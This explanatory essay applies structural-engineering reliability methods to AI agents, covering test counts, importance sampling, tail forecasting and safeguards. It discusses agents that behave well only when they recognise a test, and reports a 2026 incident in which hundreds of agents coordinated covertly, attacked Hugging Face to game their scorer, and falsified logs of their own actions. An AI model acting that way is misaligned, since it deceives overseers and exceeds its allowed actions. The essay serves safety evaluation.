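The public inquiry found that the building codes at the time hadn't considered this kind of progressive collapse. A higher β against ordinary floor loads and wind wouldn't have addressed it, because the calculation didn't include explosions. In 1970, Britain introduced a rule for buildings of five storeys or more. The designer must check that removing any one supporting member would cause only local damage. Any member that fails this check must be made strong enough to withstand a specified pressure.

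The rule is a worst-case target over a stated set of failures, namely the loss of any single supporting member. It applies regardless of how likely each loss is or what might cause it, because nobody could list every accident in advance, let alone estimate its probability. A designer can, however, check whether a building survives the loss of a wall. The rule doesn't cover the loss of two members at once.

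### The single factor of safety in American steel design

American steel designers may still use a single factor of safety. Louis Geschwindner, in *LRFD and the Structural Engineering Curriculum*, expected load and resistance factor design (LRFD) to replace it eventually, as new graduates brought the method into practice. Practising engineers were less eager to switch. In a letter from the late 1980s, reproduced in AISC's *Load and resistance factor design methodology*, a consulting engineer from Cincinnati wrote that there had been "little impetus to use it" locally. *Civil Engineering* magazine published an article titled "LRFD: still waiting" in 1991.

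The 2005 steel specification accepted both methods, largely because so many designers still used the old one. Its allowable-strength design uses the same formulas for a member's strength as the newer method, but divides the result by one factor, Ω, and compares it with the loads as they stand. As Galambos explains, the specification's committee chose Ω so that the two methods agree when the live load is three times the dead load:

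$$\Omega\,(D+3D)=\frac{1.2D+1.6\,(3D)}{\phi}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Omega=\frac{1.5}{\phi}$$

The two methods differ at other ratios of live to dead load. The single factor requires 7% more strength when the loads are equal and 2% less when the live load is five times the dead load. Designers who prefer the older, simpler method therefore usually use a little more steel, and the value of their single factor now comes from the probability calibration.

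## Whether rare agent failures can be measured before deployment

Structural engineers can estimate how often beams will fail from measurements of loads and strengths. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this doesn't work for software because programs fail under particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee, not when some measurable stress gets too high. The simplest way to find out how often an agent fails is therefore to run it many times and count the failures.

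### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of other tasks. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p would make that chance less than 5%, a tester who sees n passes can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value that the tester can't reject is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

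This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 30 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be nearly 10%.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1 task in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests instead. An agent that fails on exactly 1 task in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true failure rate has to be about 58 times lower than the target. Stricter targets take more tests. A target of 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tests without a failure, which would cost £3 million at 10p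 each.

The bound is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose agent C, which loses £50,000 on 1 task in 10 million, passes 100,000 tests. The bound is 3 in 100,000, which at £50,000 per failure gives an expected harm of £1.50 per task. A cautious operator would therefore choose agent A, whose mean is £0.50, although that is 100 times C's true mean. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about the risk instead, including what was known before the tests.

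Littlewood and Strigini do this for someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate λ. After t₀ tasks without a failure, their method gives λ the probability density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance that the next t tasks also pass is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 3 million tests without a failure, an agent has a 97% chance of processing a firm's next 100,000 invoices without one. If the developer has a thousand such customers, who process 100 million invoices between them, the chance that none of them sees a failure is only 3%.

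Both calculations assume independent tests drawn from the tasks the agent will meet. Running 1,000 invoices 3,000 times each gives 3 million tests, but it can't show that fewer than 1 invoice in a million makes the agent fail every time. For those failures, only the 1,000 distinct invoices count as tests, so the bound is 3 in 1,000.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also raises the problem that each step in an agent's run depends on the steps before it. A tester can avoid this by counting whole runs instead of steps if each run starts afresh, but not if the agent keeps a memory between runs or one run changes the accounts that the next one uses. The tester also has to restart the count when the developer replaces the underlying model.

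### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Aviation authorities ask for failure rates far below 1 in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

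Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and later fixes remove less and less of the risk. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the flight target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where making the average time between failures 3.7 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing.

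Developers can test agents faster than flight software. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. An invoice agent is closer to this case, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once on simulated invoices.

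Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. With longer tests, the main doubts concern the simulated environment and whatever judges the results. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs would raise 3,000 false alarms in 30 million tests, and somebody would have to check each one. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, the tests provide no evidence about that kind. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common claim that they had set a fixed limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the budget.

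Adding a second safeguard could reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an agent and a separate checker each fail on 1 task in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 task in a million, and a tester needs only about 3,000 clean tests of each. But the failures may not be independent. In experiments where several teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Safeguards that share a language model may be even more likely to fail together, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out. Checking directly that the pair fails on fewer than 1 task in a million still takes about 3 million tests.

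### Importance sampling

Testers can also run fewer tests by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1 time in 10,000, and a tester makes an altered copy that does so half the time. The copy gives harmful answers 5,000 times as often as the original, so the tester counts each one as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 500 of the copy's 1,000 answers are harmful, they count as 0.1 failures in 1,000 answers, or 1 in 10,000.

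This is importance sampling. The tester doesn't need to know the factor of 5,000 in advance, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of answer x, q(x) the altered copy's, and h(x) equal 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

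where the k answers on the right come from the altered copy.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried to measure rare failures using 313 harmful queries and five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The queries used no tricks to get past this training. The researchers first used brute force. For each query, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

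| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A safety test that takes one answer per query would therefore miss most of the queries that can produce harm. The 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B counts every query with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it doesn't show that the model is harmful 74% of the time.

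Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number would miss an event that rare 95% of the time. The brute-force check used only 10,000 samples per query, so it can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query in 25 ways, without trying to trick anyone, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to check, but even a much smaller change would make one wording a poor guide to the risk to users.

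Importance sampling gives unreliable estimates when the altered copy rarely or never takes some of the routes to failure. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 chance of harm consists of 2 in 100,000 by one route and 8 in 100,000 by another, and the copy takes the second route only once in a million answers. A tester with 1,000 answers will almost certainly miss the second route, and the estimate will be about five times too low. In the rare test that includes the second route, that one answer has a weight of 80 and raises the estimate to about 8%. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests because these rare overestimates offset the common underestimates.

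Long tasks make this worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. It also causes failures on purpose, which Schwarzer and Niekum note could be dangerous. An agent with real tools would have to stay in a sealed environment.

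Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the method to events as rare as 1 in a billion. They trained the altered copy to make the event more likely, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. For one family of events, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2's rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

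An estimate within a factor of 16 is good for an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, which 128 ordinary samples would not show. But the team tested events whose true probability it could establish separately, such as whether certain words appear, and the larger of its two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method from statistical physics that never found an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000 in the team's comparison.

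In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for a model's harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. The search can't find every harmful answer, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, provided that the judge correctly identifies which answers are harmful. A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds a safety limit. Showing that the model stays within the limit requires an upper bound, for which they still rely on ordinary sampling.

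### Forecasting from near misses

Importance sampling handles one prompt at a time, but a deployed model may receive billions of prompts, including worse ones than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst will be. They score how close each test comes to failure, even when it passes, which gives software something like the engineer's margin between load and strength.

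Let p be the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score ψ, and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score higher:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),\qquad \ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries exceeding a score often falls along a nearly straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line with slope a and intercept b to the ten highest test scores and extends it. The estimated score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

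On such a line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same number. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability rises from −6 to −4, so the multiplier is two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then be at −2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 at −1.78, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries in which every answer was harmless could therefore still lead to a forecast that the worst query in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

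Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for another method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

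The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The researchers expected the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive.

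Angell and colleagues combined the two techniques by using importance sampling to score each query. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst cases among the rest, which stood in for deployment, and the predictions were fairly accurate. This was an easy test, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split puts rewordings of the same query in both.

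### Training models to fail predictably

The forecast works only if the line stays straight as far as the deployment's rarest inputs and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. These assumptions can fail on real prompts, as they did when Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on toxic prompts from chatbot users. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, and in one example the forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

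If a model's scores on common inputs are only weakly related to its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

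In one of the paper's two main settings, a language model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts are strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The paper's training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't trained on, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecasts afterwards. In the other setting, an agent crosses a grid with rare traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14 there, but ordinary training to score well did about equally well.

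Making failures more predictable doesn't necessarily make them rarer. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without safeguards, its squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method prevents this increase by ignoring any correction that would raise a task's risk score, and with it the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

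A model might also lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. These results are probably a better guide to what developers can expect on real inputs than the factor of 60, since the password game was designed to make the original forecast fail.

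### When deployment differs from the tests

Each method needs something different from the test inputs:

| Method | What it assumes about deployment inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Counting failures | They come from the same distribution as the tests |
| Importance sampling | They are the prompts tested, or the tester knows how common each kind will be |
| Forecasting | They come from the same distribution, and the worst kinds already appear in the test |
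| Training for predictability | The developer has samples of them to train on |

Attackers and ordinary changes in use can both break these assumptions. If no type of task is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the rule of three still gives a bound, but it is 3k/n instead of 3/n. With k at 100, 3 million clean tests show only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 task in 10,000. An attacker who can repeat the one prompt that works makes k very large. In the password game, testing on only the mildest family of prompts raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training brought the error back down only because it used samples of the harsher prompts.

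*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low hides real failures, while one that is too high wastes investigators' time.

A more serious difficulty arises if the agent itself behaves differently when tested. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests and in deployment, it fails with probability f. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)f, so n clean tests show only that

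$$f\;\le\;\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If an agent behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them, then 3 million tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30,000 tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, they provide no evidence about how it behaves in deployment. The tester usually doesn't know what share the agent recognises. Importance sampling and forecasting don't solve this, because they only make it more efficient to measure behaviour in tests, and the tester needs to know about behaviour in deployment. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the related worry that an AI system that wants to escape supervision might cause harm only in the very rare cases where its supervisors are bound to miss it.

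Deployment at least tests the agent on the inputs it actually receives. An operator can start with a few tasks and increase the number while watching for failures, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest risk scores during deployment for the same reason. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator whose only evidence is a record without failures has a 50% chance of seeing the first one each time the total number of tasks doubles. That risk may be acceptable when a failure costs £2,000, but not when it could kill someone.

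### Which targets the evidence can support

Frequent failures are easy to measure. A test of 100,000 invoices would find about 5,000 of agent A's £10 errors and put its mean within about 3% of the true value. When the tests find no failures at all, what they can show depends on the target. Suppose an agent can't lose more than w on any task, and n independent tests all end without a loss. With 95% confidence, the chance of a loss is at most 3/n, so

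$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le\frac{3w}{n},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_q(L)\le\frac{3w}{qn}$$

Clean tests can support a quantile target without a value for w, but not a limit on the mean or on CVaR. A cap on the agent's payments supplies that value, and it also cuts the number of tests:

| Target, per task | Clean tests needed if the agent can lose £50,000 | Clean tests needed with a £5,000 cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
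| 99% quantile of zero | 300 | 300 |
| Any loss on at most 1 task in a million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Mean of at most £0.50 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% at most £15 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Maximum of at most £5,000 | No number is enough | None, if the cap works |

A tester with the model's weights could replace the 3/n upper limit with an importance-sampling estimate, which uses runs from an altered copy of the model and needs far fewer of them. That estimate is not an upper limit, because the altered copy may not fail in every way the original can. It is better suited to comparing two agents on a mean or tail measure, or to finding prompts that need attention, than to certifying that an agent meets a strict limit. A forecast from near misses predicts the risk on the worst input in 100,000, which is a quantile across inputs. A developer can use such a forecast to identify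 a release as too dangerous, but a reassuring forecast is weak evidence of safety because some forecasts have been far off.

None of the test counts in the table are valid for an agent that recognises tests, but the £5,000 cap still works as long as the agent can't get round it.

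## Whether the structural method would work for AI agents

Structural engineers chose a target probability of failure, turned it into load and resistance factors, and checked the results against decades of experience with similar structures. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of this could work for AI agents.

### The dispute over engineering practice

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called rejecting those practices wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later he described the specification he wanted, which resembles a building code. It would have hundreds of pages on how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is tolerable.

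*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to him. Its author worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. They could predict the whole device's performance from its components' tolerances, and they compared the predictions with measurements from many different tests. They couldn't test the sensor in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

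The author's objection concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Suppose such a system founded and ran a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, so nobody could have written down in advance what Bezos should do. Developers could instead list what the system must not do, but a capable system might find loopholes in the wording. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules.

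Even so, the author considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and doesn't know how anyone could apply them to AGI.

The objection is weaker for an agent with a narrow job, because an operator can say what an invoice agent, for example, should do. One commenter on the post suggested aiming for about 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. The author replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter recommended specifying only the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods do. For the invoice agent, one such condition would be access to the bank account while it reads a stranger's email. The operator can rule out that combination without predicting what the agent would do.

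On AI safety forums, some writers argue that a method too weak to certify a completely new type of bridge is also too weak for AI. Critics point out that big technology companies release software full of bugs and fix them as they come up. That works for a word processor, whose bugs rarely ruin anyone, but not for software in which a single fault can be ruinous. In 2012, a faulty software release ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in about 45 minutes. The bridge standard therefore seems right for irreversible failures, but it would be needlessly strict for agent A's £10 errors.

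### Safety factors in an agent's design

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, applied the engineers' idea of a margin to an imaginary AGI agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a score for the cars it makes, so it might try to break into its own computer and enter false production figures. Holtman surrounds the computer with 5 metres of mostly empty space and reduces the agent's score if sensors detect anything entering it.

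He caps the score for cars at twice the expected production and makes the penalty large enough to cancel the agent's largest possible gain. If the penalty were far larger, the agent might stop making cars and guard the computer instead, and it might endanger people who never meant to attack the computer.

Holtman compares the 5 metres to a bridge designer's decision to divide the strength of steel by 3. Part of that factor covers uncertainties that engineers can measure, such as variation between steel beams. The rest covers feedback problems such as wind-driven oscillation, which engineers can't fully resolve by calculation or simulation. They settle on a number through what he calls a safety culture, the written and unwritten rules a profession uses to make decisions when there is no clear scientific answer. He expects feedback to be even harder to handle in a learning agent than in a bridge,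 especially if the agent learns by interacting with people.

One of Holtman's thought experiments shows how such a margin could fail. The agent wrongly predicts that painting pink polka dots on a robot will leave the sensors only a 0.027% chance of detecting it in each time step. If the robot needs ten steps inside the building, the agent expects a 0.27% chance of a penalty, so the penalty would have to be about 370 times as large to deter it. Holtman thinks such a mistake is unlikely, but a safety factor of 3 wouldn't cover it. Nobody has measured how wrong an agent's predictions can be, whereas engineers have measured the strength of steel.

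### What calibration needs

The 1980 calibration worked under favourable conditions. The loads had fairly stable statistics and didn't depend on where a structure was weakest. Designs changed slowly, and engineers had long experience with many structures that different people had built separately.

For an agent, the loads are the tasks it receives and the conditions in which it works. These can change quickly, and a failure rate measured on one mix of invoices may not hold for another. An operator can limit the agent to the kinds of invoice that the tests covered, much as a building's owner can limit the load on a floor. This reduces the problem, but the agent then does less of the work.

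Rapid change is a bigger problem. Old snow records still help an engineer design a roof, but a developer may replace an agent's model after a few months. Engineers can also use evidence from old beams to predict how new ones will behave, because the same theory of bending applies to both. Nobody has a comparable theory for using one model's record to predict how often its replacement will fail.

Evidence about failures accumulates faster for agents than for buildings. If a thousand firms each use an agent to process 100,000 invoices a year, they will have processed 50 million after six months. If none of those led to a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 6 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. This result is strong evidence about one version of the agent on those firms' invoices, but the firms are exposed to the risk of failure while collecting that evidence.

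Calibration also requires a record of reliability that people already accept. In 1980 engineers could copy the reliability of beams that had been in use for decades. Nobody has such a record for agents, and a committee that copied the failure rates of current agents would adopt their faults as a standard.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Attackers look for weaknesses in agents, and agents sometimes look for weaknesses in the systems around them, whereas wind and snow don't seek out a building's weakest beam. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The company intended to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

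*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

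A failure rate measured on agents working alone would be a poor guide to this kind of risk. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, and if the agents share what they find, all 700 can then get in. In July, hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one had found a weakness and another had confirmed it.

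The agents were also far less varied than a sample of buildings. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Counting those that joined as about 480 separate failures would be misleading, because they had nearly the same model, the same kind of task and the same messages.

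This undermines the hope, raised by a commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, that people could build a reliable system out of the agents in a data centre if 99.9% of them behaved well, much as institutions cope with unreliable members. That works if misbehaviour is scattered among the agents, but only a small minority of these 533 agents stayed out.

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the message board, where they were sending one another requests and assignments, so it doesn't estimate how often this model misbehaves in general. These agents were a small fraction of all the agents in the test. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a quotation in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI had also switched off its filters against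 hacking for the test, and Wijk and colleagues think these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

A monitor that relies on an agent's record of its own actions could fail at the same time as the agent, because the agent may falsify that record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

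The investigators had a similar problem. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Some of the attackers were copies of the same model. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Whether different suppliers help

A firm could buy its agent from one company and the model that checks it from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) casts doubt on how much this would help. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that the correlation between any two models' errors is between 0.74 and 0.82. Overlapping training data and similar training methods may partly explain this.

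If n models have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts changes the variance of the error as follows:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the average}}{\text{variance of one model}}=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With three models and a correlation of 0.78, the variance falls by only 15%. With independent errors it would fall by 67%.

These correlations probably overstate how far the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the comparison includes.

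Other evidence concerns decisions about people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites 2022 work by Bommasani and others on how systems with shared components can exclude the same individuals. An operator can't learn from any of these findings how often a particular agent and its checker will fail on the same dangerous action.

### When a failure also disables the safeguard

That number can matter more than the reliability of either part. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a year and the operator accepts at most a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If failures are independent, the target is about 1 serious failure in 100 million tasks. Showing directly that the agent meets this target would take about 300 million tests without a serious failure.

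The operator therefore adds a safeguard that stops 99.9% of the agent's failures. The agent itself is now allowed to fail on 1 task in 100,000, and showing that it meets this limit takes only about 300,000 tests without a failure. This calculation is attractive because high reliability is expensive. One commenter on the high-reliability post, who had worked on large cloud systems, found that beyond about 99.9%, the cost of each further improvement rises much faster than the reliability.

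But some of the agent's failures may also disable the safeguard, for instance by changing the records it reads. Let p be the agent's failure rate, s the share of failures that a working safeguard misses, and d the share of failures that disable it. The combined failure rate is

$$p\,\big[d+(1-d)\,s\big]$$

If p is 1 in 100,000, s is 0.1% and d is 1%, this is 0.00001 × (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 11 in 100 million, which is eleven times the target.

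| Share of failures that disable the safeguard | Combined rate per 100 million tasks | Chance of a serious failure in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | 11 | 10% |
| 10% | 101 | 64% |

A better safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. Even if it caught every failure while working, a d of 1% would leave the combined rate at ten times the target. To meet the target, the operator has to make the agent about eleven times as reliable or find a safeguard that the agent's failures are much less likely to disable.

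Showing that d is below 0.1% requires observing about 3,000 failures, none of which disables the safeguard. If the agent fails once per 100,000 tasks, the tester would have to run about 300 million tasks to observe 3,000 failures, which is as many tasks as it would take to test the agent and safeguard together. Testers can cause failures on purpose instead, but those may not resemble natural failures.

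Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. Five of the conditions could defeat training on human feedback, and the same five could defeat two other inexpensive methods, training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. They attribute this overlap to the methods' reliance on the same standard training process. They stress that their theoretical analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that developers shouldn't multiply the failure rates of these methods as if they were independent.

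An operator can avoid estimating d by borrowing the rule Britain introduced after the Ronan Point collapse, that a building must survive the loss of any one supporting member. The operator would assume that the safeguard has failed and work out what the agent could do without it. In this example, the agent would have about ten serious failures a year, so the design doesn't pass if even one would be intolerable. If the bank separately enforced a low limit on payments, the firm might be able to absorb ten losses. The bank's software is also less likely than a second language model to share the agent's faults.

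### A qualification procedure for agents

Firms can already use part of the engineers' approach for ordinary errors. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a procedure from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough for one particular job. Their measure is the reliability of the agent and its human reviewers together. The procedure has four steps:

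1. The firm states a reliability target and what counts as success.
2. It runs the agent on one set of cases and chooses the cheapest rule for sending work to a person that appears to meet the target.
3. It freezes that rule and applies it to a second set of cases that played no part in choosing it.
4. It approves the agent only if a 95% lower confidence bound on the combined reliability meets the target.

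The firm can add a limit on the probability of a severe event or on CVaR.

The researchers tried this on medical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. They tested 16 agents on 750 cases, using half to choose each rule and half to check it. The rule accepted an answer if the agent's stated confidence was high enough and otherwise sent it to a clinician. If k is the share of answers accepted, a the accuracy of those answers, and h the accuracy of the clinicians, the combined reliability is

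$$R=k\,a+(1-k)\,h$$

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first set of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, a difference of one case out of 375. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. About 84% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

The exact gap in review depends partly on how finely each agent states its confidence. Two other agents were equally accurate, but the one with the more informative confidence had no suitable cut-off closer to the target, so it needed 61.9% review while the other needed 33.9%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents across many targets.

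Separating the two sets of cases affected the results. GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a clinician, which amounts to not deploying it. When choosing the rules, the researchers had aimed 5 percentage points above each target. Across all the agents and targets tested, 95% of the rules qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. The margin works like a safety factor, and the researchers could check on new cases whether it was large enough.

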